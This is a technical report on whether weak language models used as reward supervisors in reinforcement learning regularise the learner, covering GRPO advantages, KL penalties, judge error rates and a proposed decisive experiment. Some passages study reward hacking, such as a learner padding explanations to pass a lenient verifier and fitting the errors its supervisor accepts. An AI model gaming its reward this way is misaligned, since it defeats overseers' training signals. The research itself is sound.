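# Whether small, weak models used as reward supervisors in training regularise learning

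## How one model's scores train another

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each response a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that responses with high rewards become more likely. Sometimes the scoring procedure is a program that runs a piece of code against its tests or compares a final number with the known answer. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). No simple program can check whether the description of an image is complete, so for tasks like this a second language model often supplies the reward. The model in training is the learner, and any model whose output becomes the learner's reward is its supervisor.

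Supervisors are often weaker than the models they score, so the learner may pick up its supervisor's mistakes. Some hold that the weakness can also be useful. Judging that idea requires knowing how a score changes a model and which kind of weakness is meant, since "weak" covers several unrelated deficiencies.

### One training step

A widely used algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which came out of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek in 2024. A step starts with a prompt, to which the learner writes a group of responses. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCap*, use groups of eight; Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, use groups of sixteen. The supervisor scores each response, and the algorithm turns the scores into group-relative advantages. The advantage of response i is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's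 standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose the learner answers an arithmetic question four times and the supervisor gives the answers 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5, every reward lies 0.5 away from it, and so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. (This is the population standard deviation. Some code divides by one less than the group size, which turns the ones into 0.87 and leaves the pattern alone.)

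If the supervisor wrongly accepts one of the two bad answers, the rewards become 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the advantages become about +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 and −1.73. Training then reinforces the accepted bad answer as strongly as the good ones, and reinforces the good ones less than before. If the supervisor accepts all four answers, every advantage is zero and the learner learns nothing from the group, however many of the answers were wrong, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out.

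Training therefore depends only on how the rewards within a group compare with one another. A supervisor that marks everything harshly does no harm by doing so, because rewards of 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1 produce the same advantages as 1, 1, 0 and 0.

The update raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers the probability of the rest. It adjusts each token (a word or a piece of one), but GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, which *FIPO* (2026) describes as uniform credit. The supervisor's single score therefore affects the whole response. If a response reaches the right answer through bad reasoning, the update reinforces the bad reasoning along with the answer.

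In the form that *DAPO* (2025) gives, the algorithm maximises the following quantity, averaged over tokens and responses:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − β · KL

Here ρ is the token's probability under the current learner divided by its probability under the slightly older copy that wrote the group. The clip removes any gain from moving this ratio beyond a narrow band. With ε at 0.2, if a token has a positive advantage, raising its probability more than 20 per cent above its value under the older copy does not improve the objective further. A single mistaken score can therefore change the learner only a little in one step, but many mistaken scores that push it in the same direction can change it a lot over a thousand steps.

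The last term penalises the learner for moving away from a frozen reference model, usually the learner as it was before reinforcement learning began. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the two models differ. To compute it, one samples responses from the current learner and averages the logarithm of the ratio of the learner's probability for each response to the frozen model's. The result is zero when the two models agree and grows as the learner gives more probability to text that the frozen model would rarely produce. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty. When β is large, the learner has to gain enough reward from each departure to outweigh the penalty, which limits how far it can move in response to an odd score.

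Practice varies. *VisionFoundry* (2026) sets β to 0.01. *CapRL* (2025) keeps the penalty to stabilise training, whereas *Empowering RepoQA-Agent based on Reinforcement Learning Driven by Monte-carlo Tree Search* (2025) removes it to let the learner explore more. Ma and colleagues and Plesner and colleagues also remove it. Where the penalty is used, a good outcome may be due to the penalty holding the learner back from the weak supervisor's errors, rather than to the supervisor itself.

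### What a supervisor does

Some supervisors are reward models that predict preferences. Developers train them on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the preferred response in each pair labelled. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that response a is preferred to response b is σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r is the reward model's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal scores give each response a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 gives the higher-scoring response a chance of about 88 per cent. The score estimates how much the people or models that labelled the pairs would have liked a response, not whether the response is correct.

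A judge or verifier decides whether a response is right. The task is very easy in *VisionFoundry*, where a language model with three billion parameters (3B) compares the learner's answer with the known answer and returns yes or no. Plesner and colleagues set a much harder task, in which a judge is given a Python program and its unit tests and must predict, without running any code, whether each test would pass. They then run the tests to measure how often the judge was right. The test results are the reference reward in that experiment, meaning the trusted measure of quality that the supervisor only approximates.

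Finally, a reader tries to use the response rather than assess it. In *CapRL*, the learner writes a caption for an image, and a text-only model then answers multiple-choice questions about the image from the caption alone. The caption's reward is the share of questions answered correctly. Ma and colleagues combine a reader with a judge. Their reader uses the learner's caption and the user's request to write its own reply, and the judge checks whether that reply and the learner's own answer agree on whether the situation is safe. The caption gets a score for how much it describes if the two agree, and zero otherwise.

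### Four senses of "weak"

A supervisor may be weak because it is small or inaccurate, because its scores are unstable, or because it lacks information that the learner has. Writers on the subject often conflate these weaknesses, but a supervisor can have one without another, and a result about one need not hold for the others.

Size is the easiest measure of a judge to state and the least informative. The 3B judge in *VisionFoundry* supervises learners of 3B, 7B and 11B, so it is as large as one learner and less than a third the size of another, though its job is always just to compare two answers. Larger judges are also not always more accurate. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, Shen, Tu and Wang (2026) tested several judges on grade-school mathematics before using any for training. With one style of prompt, Qwen3-8B scored 86.5,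 the larger Gemma3-12B 79.5, and Llama3.1-8B, the same size as the first, only 72.0, on a scale where checking the true answer scores 100. With a different style of prompt, Qwen3-8B itself scored only 74.5. Accuracy depends on the task and the prompt as well as the model, so parameter count is a poor proxy for it. Even "small" is ambiguous, because one of the judges in Plesner and colleagues' experiments has 30 billion parameters but activates only about three billion of them for each token, so it needs a lot of storage but fairly little computation to run.

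An unstable supervisor can give different verdicts on the same output. In *CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), the text-only reader tends to favour answer options in certain positions, so its answer to a question can change with the order of the options. *CapRL++* therefore shuffles the options at every call and averages over eight sampled questions. With the options in a fixed order, this bias would be a persistent error, repeated on the same kind of output. Shuffling makes it a resampled error, which varies from call to call, and averaging then removes most of it. A stable supervisor can still be wrong. The judges in Plesner and colleagues run at temperature zero, which removes sampling randomness, so a judge will tend to repeat the same mistake each time it scores the same program.

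Most of these supervisors are frozen during training while the learner keeps changing. A supervisor that judged the learner's early responses well may therefore judge its later, different responses badly.

A supervisor's restricted access has nothing to do with its ability. A 14B reader that takes only text could supervise a 4B learner that sees images. The reader would be the larger model and perhaps the better reasoner, but it could not see the image. Ma and colleagues come close to this case. They train 2B and 4B learners with a 4B reader and a 20B judge, neither of which sees the image. A 14B text-only model also read their captions, but only in evaluation. The 20B judge is five to ten times the size of the learners, yet it cannot tell a false caption from a true one, and its score measures how much the caption describes, accurately or not.

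The reader is deliberately not shown the image, because if it were, a correct answer would not be evidence that the caption is good.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) uses "weak supervision" differently from this report. The paper's definition covers scarce training data, noisy rewards, and rewards that a model derives without any labels. A training set of a few examples with perfect scores is weak supervision under that definition, but not as this report uses the term.

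### Why anyone uses a weak supervisor

The usual reason for using a small model as the judge is that it takes less compute. A benchmark calls a judge once per test item, but training calls it for every response to every prompt. Plesner and colleagues draw 48 prompts at a time with sixteen responses each, which makes 768 responses per batch and about 200,000 over 260 batches. With three unit tests per program, a judge that rules on each test separately would make about 600,000 judgments in a single run. Ma and colleagues' settings produce about 100,000 responses, and each one in the required format needs a reader's reply and several judgments.

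Designers respond by shrinking the model or the work. *CapRL* credits its 3B reader with making training highly efficient. Shen and colleagues keep a larger judge but ask it for one token. The judge reads the learner's reasoning, and the reward comes from comparing the probabilities it assigns to "Yes" and "No" as the next word:

σ((log p(Yes) − log p(No)) / τ)

where τ controls how sharply the score reacts and any score below a set threshold becomes zero. The judge never writes out an argument, which saves nearly all of the expense.

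The other reason is that the most capable models have no stronger model to supervise them, and in time human experts may not be stronger than them on many tasks either. *Weak-to-strong* training studies this situation on a small scale by having a weaker model supervise a stronger one. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* trains a weak reward model on trusted labels, uses it to label preferences for a stronger one, and compares the result with a strong model trained directly on the trusted labels. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the weak model only has to write a useful criticism of the strong model's attempt, and does not need to know the answer or judge the attempt.

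A developer might pick a 3B judge to save money or because nothing better is available. Neither reason implies that the judge's weakness helps, and the developer would normally expect worse results than a stronger judge would give.

### Measuring a yes-or-no supervisor

For a supervisor that accepts or rejects, four counts describe its behaviour on a set of responses. Take 100 responses, of which the reference reward marks 40 as correct:

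| | Supervisor accepts | Supervisor rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Incorrect responses | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Total | 54 | 46 | 100 |

The true positive rate (TPR, which many papers call recall) is the share of correct responses that the supervisor accepts, here 36/40 or 0.90. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect responses that the supervisor accepts, here 18/60 or 0.30. Precision is the share of the supervisor's accepted responses that are correct, here 36/54 or about 0.67. J is TPR − FPR, here 0.60.

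J matters because GRPO learns from differences in reward between responses. With rewards of 1 and 0, a correct response earns 0.90 on average and an incorrect one 0.30, and J is the difference, 0.60. A perfect supervisor has a J of 1, and one that decides by coin toss has a J of 0. A supervisor that accepts everything also has a J of 0, even though its judgements would be 90% accurate for a learner that answers correctly 90% of the time. A negative J means that the supervisor accepts incorrect responses more often than correct ones.

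Precision needs more care because, as Plesner and colleagues stress, it depends on the learner as well as the supervisor. If both rates in the table stay the same and the learner improves until 80 of its 100 responses are correct, the supervisor accepts 72 correct and 6 incorrect responses. J stays at 0.60, but precision rises from 0.67 to 0.92 even though the supervisor has not changed. In a real run, the two rates may also change, because the learner's later mistakes may differ from its early ones.

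### The two claims

The regularisation claim is that a weak supervisor can produce a better learner than a stronger one would, because the weak supervisor's scores are too crude or noisy for the learner to fit the quirks of the reward. "Better" has to mean a higher reference reward on prompts kept out of training. Evidence for the claim must show that the learner does better because the supervisor is weak, not just that a weak supervisor does little harm.

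The sufficiency claim is that when a weak reader answers a question correctly, the text it was given contained enough information to determine the answer. *CapRL* reasons this way when it treats the accuracy of a reader that cannot see the image as depending entirely on how complete and accurate the caption is. The weaker the reader, the argument goes, the less it could have contributed from its own knowledge. But a reader can also guess a multiple-choice answer correctly, and some questions give their answers away. *CapRL* therefore discards questions that a separate 3B model can answer without the image, though this removes the questions the reader could answer without the caption only to the extent that the two models know and guess the same things.

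## What would count as regularisation

A regulariser is a change to training that gives up some fit to the training objective and improves performance on held-out cases. *Regularization for Deep Learning* (2017) quotes a similar textbook definition, in which the change should lower test error but not training error, and finds it slightly restrictive because many techniques called regularisation lower both. The restrictive definition is the useful one for judging weak supervisors, because if a supervisor improved the learner on both training prompts and new prompts, the result could be explained by good supervision without regularisation.

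The definition gives two predictions about two copies of a learner, one trained under a weak supervisor and the other under a strong one. If the weakness regularises, the weakly supervised copy should score lower when the strong supervisor grades both on the training prompts, and higher when the reference reward grades both on new prompts. There must also be something to overfit, usually the strong supervisor's quirks. If the strong supervisor is itself the reference reward, the learner can overfit only the training prompts. Plesner and colleagues, for example, train on only 374 programming problems, so the learner sees each one about 33 times in a run.

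### Weight decay, early stopping and label smoothing

Weight decay adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss (the error that training minimises), where w stands for the model's weights. Suppose a model has a single weight and its loss on the training data is ½(w − 3)², which is lowest at w = 3. With λ at 0.5, the penalty moves the minimum to 3/(1 + λ) = 2, so the model fits the training data worse. If noise had raised the estimate to 3 from a true value of 2.2, the model will do better on new data, but if the true value is 3, it will do worse. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (2017) shows that, for linear models with Gaussian noise and weights, the best penalty strength is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the true weights, which is zero when the data have no noise.

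Early stopping leaves the loss alone and ends training before the minimum. For gradient descent from zero on a smooth convex loss L, with step size η, *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) proves that the weights after t steps satisfy, for any other weights u,

‖wₜ − u‖²/(2ηt) + L(wₜ) ≤ L(u) + ‖u‖²/(2ηt)

The right-hand side is the loss of u plus a weight-decay penalty that shrinks as t grows. So t steps of training reach a loss no higher than the minimum of this sum over u, which balances low loss against small weights. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) calls this kind of effect implicit because the penalty is not in the objective. A weak supervisor would also have to regularise implicitly.

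Label smoothing changes the target. A classifier normally trains towards a probability of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) mixes that target q with a fixed distribution u:

q′(k) = (1 − ε)·q(k) + ε·u(k)

With ten classes, a uniform u and ε at 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others, so the model's loss does not keep falling as its confidence rises. Replacing the correct label with a random draw from u, with probability ε, gives the same target on average. *An Investigation of how Label Smoothing Affects Generalization* (2020) lists a modest drop in the error rate on the ImageNet image collection, from 23.1 to 22.8 per cent. It also argues that if smoothing regularises, some intermediate strength should work best. Likewise, if weak supervisors regularise, the held-out reference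 reward should rise and then fall as the supervisor becomes gradually weaker.

A technique may be known as a regulariser without acting as one. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, found that weight decay lowers the training loss of large language models, which see most of their training text about once. They conclude that weight decay helps by changing the course of training and is never useful as an explicit regulariser.

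### Four effects that resemble regularisation

Noise tolerance means losing little when the reward contains errors. When Plesner and colleagues inverted the test results of a random 20 per cent of groups, the learner finished about 0.6 points below the clean baseline, with a confidence interval from 2.9 points below to 1.8 above. They say that a regularising benefit remains untested. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained learners on medical, legal and financial tasks under a range of judges. Learners trained with one inexpensive judge, Gemma 4 26B, scored on average only 0.010 below those trained with the best judge available. This result supports using a cheaper judge to save money, but it is not evidence that a cheaper judge teaches better.

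In the same experiments, a learner scored 0.37 on one medical evaluation after training under GPT oss 20B and 0.46 after training under Grok 4.20, although GPT oss 20B agreed more often with the reference judges. This result could easily mislead, because agreement on individual grading criteria does not measure whether a judge correctly ranks competing responses to one prompt, and GRPO learns from that ranking. Grok 4.20 may have been the better supervisor for training despite its lower agreement.

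Slower learning can look like regularisation because it has the same effect as early stopping. If a noisy supervisor moves the learner less per step, and long training under a strong supervisor does damage, the slower learner will look better after the same number of steps. The developer could have got the same benefit by stopping the strongly supervised run sooner. Conclusions can therefore depend on which checkpoints are compared. In Plesner and colleagues' runs with Llama 3.1 8B, training on executed tests peaked at 0.658 and ended at 0.505, while a run with 10 per cent of groups inverted peaked at 0.651 and ended at 0.542. The noisy run ended higher despite a slightly lower peak, but there was only one such run. Where training includes a KL penalty, a weaker reward signal also increases the penalty's relative weight, which a developer could do by raising β.

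A supervisor's errors can also speed up learning. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove this for a simplified learner in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. In the simplest version, the logit of a response (the number the model converts into a probability) grows at a rate equal to the response's probability times its advantage, here the reward minus the average reward. Suppose 89 per cent of responses are worth 0, 10 per cent are a mediocre answer worth 0.5, and 1 per cent are the best answer, worth 1. The average reward is 0.06. The mediocre answer's logit grows at 0.10 × 0.44 = 0.044 and the best answer's at 0.01 × 0.94 = 0.0094, so training pulls the learner towards the mediocre answer. A supervisor that wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0 removes this pull. The best answer's logit then grows at about 0.0099, while the mediocre answer's falls slightly. The learner reaches the best answer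 sooner, but it does so on the training prompts too, so it gives up no fit to them. A supervisor whose scores vary more within a group of responses can also speed up learning.

Finally, a change in output style can look like regularisation. Plesner and colleagues deduct 0.25 for a response without a properly marked code block, and the noise they inject does not affect this penalty. Early responses often ran out of space before finishing, so part of the learner's improvement may come from finishing and formatting its answers rather than from better programming. Similarly, a supervisor that can follow only short, plain answers will encourage them, and those answers will score better on an evaluation with a length limit. The benefit may be real, but it comes from a change in the learner's objective.

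### The argument in three premises

The regularisation claim needs all of the following to be true:

1. The weak supervisor's scores depart from the reference reward.
2. The departures block narrow or exploitable solutions more than they block good ones.
3. The resulting gain on held-out cases exceeds the loss from a poorer training signal.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) provides a good setting for testing these premises. Their learner, a 4B model, explains why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request by citing features such as the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can determine exactly which features mattered and score every explanation. They trained the learner for 150 steps with either this exact reward or one of seven kinds of degraded supervisor, then scored each resulting model exactly on 96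 cases from policies not used in training. The learner scored 0.731 before training. After training with the exact reward, it scored 0.838 with one random seed and 0.905 with another.

The departures in premise 1 have to change how responses rank within a group. One degraded supervisor worked from a copy of the policy with a rule missing, and its scores were 0.31 to 0.38 too low. Its learners still reached 0.875 and 0.840, within the range of learners trained on the exact reward. Shang and colleagues prove that errors on responses the learner rarely writes also have little effect. And a small supervisor may make almost no errors if its task is as easy as the one in *VisionFoundry*.

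Most of the dispute is about premise 2. Random errors do not satisfy it by themselves, because they affect good and exploitable responses alike. Other errors do the opposite of what the premise requires. One of the degraded supervisors checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, and a learner can always pass that check by citing nearly everything. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5, and the exact score fell to 0.667, below where the learner had started.

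Even a supervisor that satisfies the premise may not support the claim. Suppose a strong judge accepts 95 per cent of good explanations and 60 per cent of padded ones, while a weak judge accepts 80 and 30 per cent. J on these responses is then 0.35 for the strong judge and 0.50 for the weak one. If training tends to produce padding, the weak judge is the more informative supervisor for that training, and is weak only in size or average benchmark score. Its advantage would then come from judging padding more accurately, and a strong judge improved in the same respect should do better still. Weakness itself would help only if the judge's errors had some other effect, such as making narrow solutions unstable during training. The work on label noise below describes such a mechanism.

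Premise 3 is about size, and the exact scores are discouraging. Arunkumar and colleagues also trained a learner under a supervisor that randomly misread which features the learner had cited. The learner scored 0.821 when the chance of misreading each feature was 5 per cent, 0.678 and 0.648 with two seeds at 15 per cent, and 0.641 at 30 per cent. The scores show no initial rise as misreading increases, although a benefit below 5 per cent would not show up.

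### Precedents from supervised learning

The best-known case of a poor teacher helping a better student comes from knowledge distillation, in which one network (the student) trains partly on the output probabilities of another (the teacher). In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*, Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019) stopped training a teacher after one pass through the data, when it classified only 15.48 per cent of a set of images correctly. A student that scored 68.38 per cent on its own reached 70.65 per cent with this teacher and 71.05 per cent with the fully trained version.

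One comparison even favours the weaker teacher. A larger network, stopped at 45.82 per cent accuracy after a quarter of its training, brought the student to 71.45 per cent, against 71.04 for the fully trained version. With a different student the two versions tied, at 72.11 and 72.15. Yuan and colleagues explain the results through the loss

(1 − α)·H(q, p) + α·KL(pᵗ, p)

where H measures the mismatch between the true labels q and the student's probabilities p, and pᵗ is the teacher's output, softened so that it is less confident. Swapping the teacher's output for a uniform distribution gives label smoothing. A bad teacher with softened outputs therefore acts much like smoothing, and the student benefits without learning anything true from it.

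Later work limits how far this lesson applies. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) found that more accurate teachers generally produce better students, though not in proportion to the teacher's accuracy. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) found that label smoothing can make a teacher more accurate but less effective at training students.

Research on label noise supplies the missing mechanism. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, add fresh random noise with an average of zero to each label at every training step. Once a model h with weights θ fits the n original labels perfectly, the noise keeps knocking the weights about, and the knocks are larger where the predictions are more sensitive to the weights. Over time the model drifts towards weights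 that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖∇h(xᵢ, θ)‖²

which is the average squared sensitivity of its predictions on the training data. In one demonstration, the task is to recover a simple 100 × 100 matrix from partial measurements. Training quickly fits the measurements with or without noise, but only the noisy version goes on to recover the matrix, and it takes much longer to do so than to fit the measurements.

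*Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021) extends the result to larger step sizes. Training with label noise settles near a point where the slope of L + λR is close to zero, so the noise adds a penalty, λR, to the ordinary loss L. R penalises sharp minima, where a small change in the weights raises the loss steeply. The penalty's strength is λ = ησ²/B, where η is the step size, σ² is the noise variance and B is the batch size, so doubling the batch size halves the penalty.

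### Why the precedents may not carry over

In distillation, the true labels stay in the loss. If the teacher's weight α is below one half, the correct class has the largest share of the combined target however wrong the teacher is. If the teacher's output is close to uniform, this holds for almost any α. A learner whose only reward comes from a weak supervisor has no true labels to offset the supervisor's errors.

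The label-noise results also depend on independent errors that average to zero. A judge's persistent errors do not average out, and the learner can fit a repeated mistake just as it fits a correct score. Even random reward errors differ from label smoothing, which moves the target itself from 1 to 0.91. If a yes-or-no reward r flips with probability p, its average value is p + (1 − 2p)r. When p is below one half, this average is still highest for the correct response, so the learner's goal does not change. The fluctuations might still produce a penalty of the kind Blanc and colleagues describe, but it would have to act within a few hundred steps.

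The most serious difference is that in reinforcement learning the learner generates its own training data. A language model can produce more of the responses that its supervisor wrongly accepts, whereas an image classifier has no such influence over how many mislabelled images it sees. In the simplified learner above, suppose 20 per cent of responses are correct, 30 per cent are wrong but accepted, and 50 per cent are rejected. The average reward is 0.5, so every accepted response has an advantage of 0.5. The logit of the correct response grows at 0.10 and that of the accepted mistake at 0.15. The mistake's logit grows faster because the mistake was more common to begin with, and it grows faster still as the mistake becomes more common.

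Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse the general case of a fixed supervisor that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. Suppose the supervisor at first accepts 50 per cent of the learner's responses, and 10 per cent of those accepted are wrong. If training raises these figures to 60 and 30 per cent, the reward goes up while the share of all responses that are correct falls from 45 to 42 per cent. They also prove that this fall cannot be detected from the training record, because the record would look the same if every accepted response were correct. A regulariser that uses only the learner and the supervisor cannot guarantee fewer accepted mistakes without also losing correct responses. A KL penalty, for instance, limits how far the learner moves, whether it moves towards correct responses or wrong ones.

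### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive test needs a task with a trustworthy reference reward, such as programming with thorough hidden tests, and these conditions:

| Condition | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | The claim under test |
| Strong supervisor, full training | The basic comparison |
| Strong supervisor, stopped at its best checkpoint | Shows whether stopping early gives the same gain |
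| Strong supervisor with random errors at the weak supervisor's rates | Shows whether any errors would do, or only the weak model's own |

The experimenter should compare the weak and strong runs at equal KL divergence from the starting model, as well as after equal numbers of steps. Otherwise, a model that has only moved less from its starting point may be mistaken for one that has learned better. The experimenter should use a separate validation set to choose the early-stopped run's checkpoint, and leave the final test set untouched until every choice is fixed. Only the reference reward should score the test set. The results should also include response length and the share of properly formatted answers, to reveal any change in style.

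The random errors added to the strong supervisor's judgements must account for the mistakes it already makes. Suppose the weak supervisor has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, and the strong one 0.96 and 0.16. Randomly turning 7 per cent of the strong supervisor's acceptances into rejections, and 18 per cent of its rejections into acceptances, reproduces the weak supervisor's rates. The acceptance rate becomes 0.96 × 0.93 + 0.04 × 0.18 = 0.90 for correct responses and 0.16 × 0.93 + 0.84 × 0.18 = 0.30 for incorrect ones. Both supervisors' rates will drift as the learner changes, so the experimenter must measure them again during training and adjust these percentages.

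Weak supervision would count as regularisation if the weakly supervised learner beat the strong run, both at equal distance and at the strong run's best early checkpoint, while scoring lower under the strong supervisor on the training prompts. If the run with random errors did equally well, noise would be the regulariser, and a developer could add it to any supervisor. If the weakly supervised learner beat that run too, this would suggest that the benefit comes from the particular responses the weak supervisor rejects, which would again raise the question of whether it is really the weaker judge of them.

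A test needs several seeds because the result can reverse from one to another. In Arunkumar and colleagues' experiments, the supervisor with the missing rule scored 0.037 higher than the exact reward with one seed and 0.065 lower with the other. Their design is the closest so far to what is needed, but it has no comparison at equal distance and no early-stopped control, and they ran several conditions only once. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* compares many more supervisors, but its reference judges were too expensive to use for training a learner.

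The compute required is not prohibitive. In the coding experiments of Plesner and colleagues, scores late in training varied between clean runs with a standard deviation of 0.014. With that much variation, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of two percentage points takes about eight runs per condition, and a difference of one point takes about 31. The early-stopped condition reuses checkpoints from the strong run, so three sets of eight runs would be enough for a two-point effect. At the 64 GPU-hours per run that Plesner and colleagues needed, that is roughly 1,500 GPU-hours, excluding compute for the supervisors, or about a seventh of what *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* used. The test set would have to be much larger than the 90 validation problems Plesner and colleagues used, since with so few, the choice of problems alone can shift a score by about three points.

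## Random errors in the reward

The simplest weak supervisor to analyse is an unstable one that makes mistakes at random. It rejects some correct responses and accepts some incorrect ones, but chance alone decides which, so the learner cannot exploit them. These errors are the closest match in reinforcement learning to the label noise that Blanc and colleagues studied in supervised learning. If noise in the reward regularises a learner, it should do so when the errors are random.

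### What a flip does to a group

If the supervisor flips a reward r of 1 or 0 with probability p, the average reward is, as before,

(1 − p)·r + p·(1 − r) = p + (1 − 2p)·r

If each reward flips with probability p = 0.2, a correct response earns 0.8 on average and an incorrect one earns 0.2, so the difference between them shrinks from 1 to 0.6. Subtracting the group's mean removes the constant p and leaves this smaller difference. At p = 0.5, the difference is zero. The same relationship holds when the reward is the share of unit tests passed and each test result flips with probability p.

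GRPO does not see this average, however. It standardises the rewards that the supervisor actually gave, one group at a time, so it matters which rewards flip together. If a whole group flips, each reward r becomes 1 − r and the mean m becomes 1 − m. The distance of each reward from the mean changes sign, since (1 − r) − (1 − m) = −(r − m), and the standard deviation stays the same. Every advantage A therefore becomes −A, and the average over flips is

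(1 − p)·A + p·(−A) = (1 − 2p)·A

When p is 0.2, the advantages are reversed in one group in five, which pushes the learner in exactly the wrong direction. The other four groups push it in the right direction, so the usual advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1 average +0.6, +0.6, −0.6 and −0.6.

When rewards flip independently rather than a whole group at a time, rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 can become 1, 1, 1 and 0, as in the earlier example, and training then reinforces one mistake along with the correct responses. Averaged over all combinations of flips at p = 0.1, a correct response in this group still has an advantage of about 0.82, compared with 0.80 when whole groups flip. However, independent flips introduce errors into far more groups. With sixteen responses per group and a 10 per cent flip rate, whole-group flips leave 90 per cent of groups without errors, while independent flips leave only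 0.9¹⁶, or about 19 per cent.

Standardising also magnifies a lone error. Suppose all sixteen responses in a group are correct. If every reward flips to 0, every advantage is still zero, as it would be without errors. If only one reward flips, that response's advantage is −√15, or about −3.9, and the other fifteen get about +0.26 each. On a hard problem where all sixteen responses are wrong, a single response accepted by mistake gets about +3.9. These false signals cancel over many groups, but each one disturbs learning, and they become more common as the learner improves and more of its groups are entirely correct.

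### The J model

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, follow such errors through a whole training run. Their simplest model sorts the learner's responses to a prompt into good and bad, and asks what happens to b, the share that is bad. One logit determines b. A training step changes the logit in proportion to b(1 − b) times the gap between the average advantages of good and bad responses. That gap is J/σ, because good responses earn J more than bad ones on average and GRPO divides by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards. Converting the change in the logit into a change in b brings in a second factor of b(1 − b). The result is

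db/dt = −η · (J/σ) · b²(1 − b)²

where η is the learning rate. If the supervisor accepts a share q of all responses, σ² = q(1 − q). Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J settles the direction. When J is positive, bad responses die out. When J is zero, nothing pushes b either way and it drifts with the luck of sampling. When J is negative, bad responses take over.

The supervisor in the table of 100 responses has a TPR of 0.90, an FPR of 0.30 and a J of 0.60. If the learner is wrong 60 per cent of the time, this supervisor accepts 54 per cent of responses, so σ is about 0.50 and the gap is 0.60/0.50, or 1.2. A perfect supervisor would accept 40 per cent, so σ would be 0.49 and the gap 1/0.49, or 2.04. The learner therefore learns at 59 per cent of the speed it would with a perfect supervisor.

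The noisy supervisor slows learning more as the learner improves. When 10 per cent of responses are bad, learning is 49 per cent as fast as under a perfect supervisor, and when 1 per cent are bad, it is 19 per cent as fast. Under a perfect supervisor, a learner that is nearly always right gets nearly identical rewards, so σ becomes small and the few remaining mistakes get very large penalties. A supervisor that wrongly rejects a tenth of correct responses keeps σ near 0.3 however good the learner becomes. Late in training, the share of bad responses falls as 1/t² under the perfect supervisor but only as 1/t under the noisy one. Halving the remaining errors therefore means extending training to about 1.4 times its current length under the perfect supervisor and to twice its current length under the noisy one.

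Rad and colleagues extend the model to several correct approaches and several kinds of mistake. Training then concentrates on whichever correct approach was the most common at the start. Noise cannot prevent this narrowing in the model, because the factor J/σ multiplies both the rate at which mistakes disappear and the rate at which the correct responses narrow, leaving their ratio unchanged. As long as J is positive, a learner trained with noise passes through the same states as one trained without it, only later. Any benefit from noise in this model would therefore be the benefit of early stopping.

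These conclusions rest on strong assumptions. The model treats each prompt separately, so learning on one problem doesn't affect another. The supervisor has one acceptance rate for all correct responses and one for all incorrect ones, so no kind of mistake is more likely to be accepted than any other. Training steps are small, groups are large and freshly sampled, and the learner already answers correctly some of the time. There is also no KL penalty. With one, b settles where the effects of the reward and the penalty balance, and a lower J leaves more bad responses at that point. Noise then affects the final result of training as well as its speed.

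To test the model, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems with groups of eight, no KL penalty and a separate random flip for each response. The learner solved about 12.8 per cent of 594 held-out problems at the first attempt before training. After two passes through the training problems, the averages over five runs were:

| J | FPR | Share of correct responses rejected | Problems solved |
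|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% |

The turning point is at J = 0, as the model predicts. Learners trained on noisy rewards were still behind when training stopped, so the experiment does not show that they eventually catch up, and Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about what longer training would do. Scores also fall with every reduction in J, whereas a regulariser of moderate strength should raise them.

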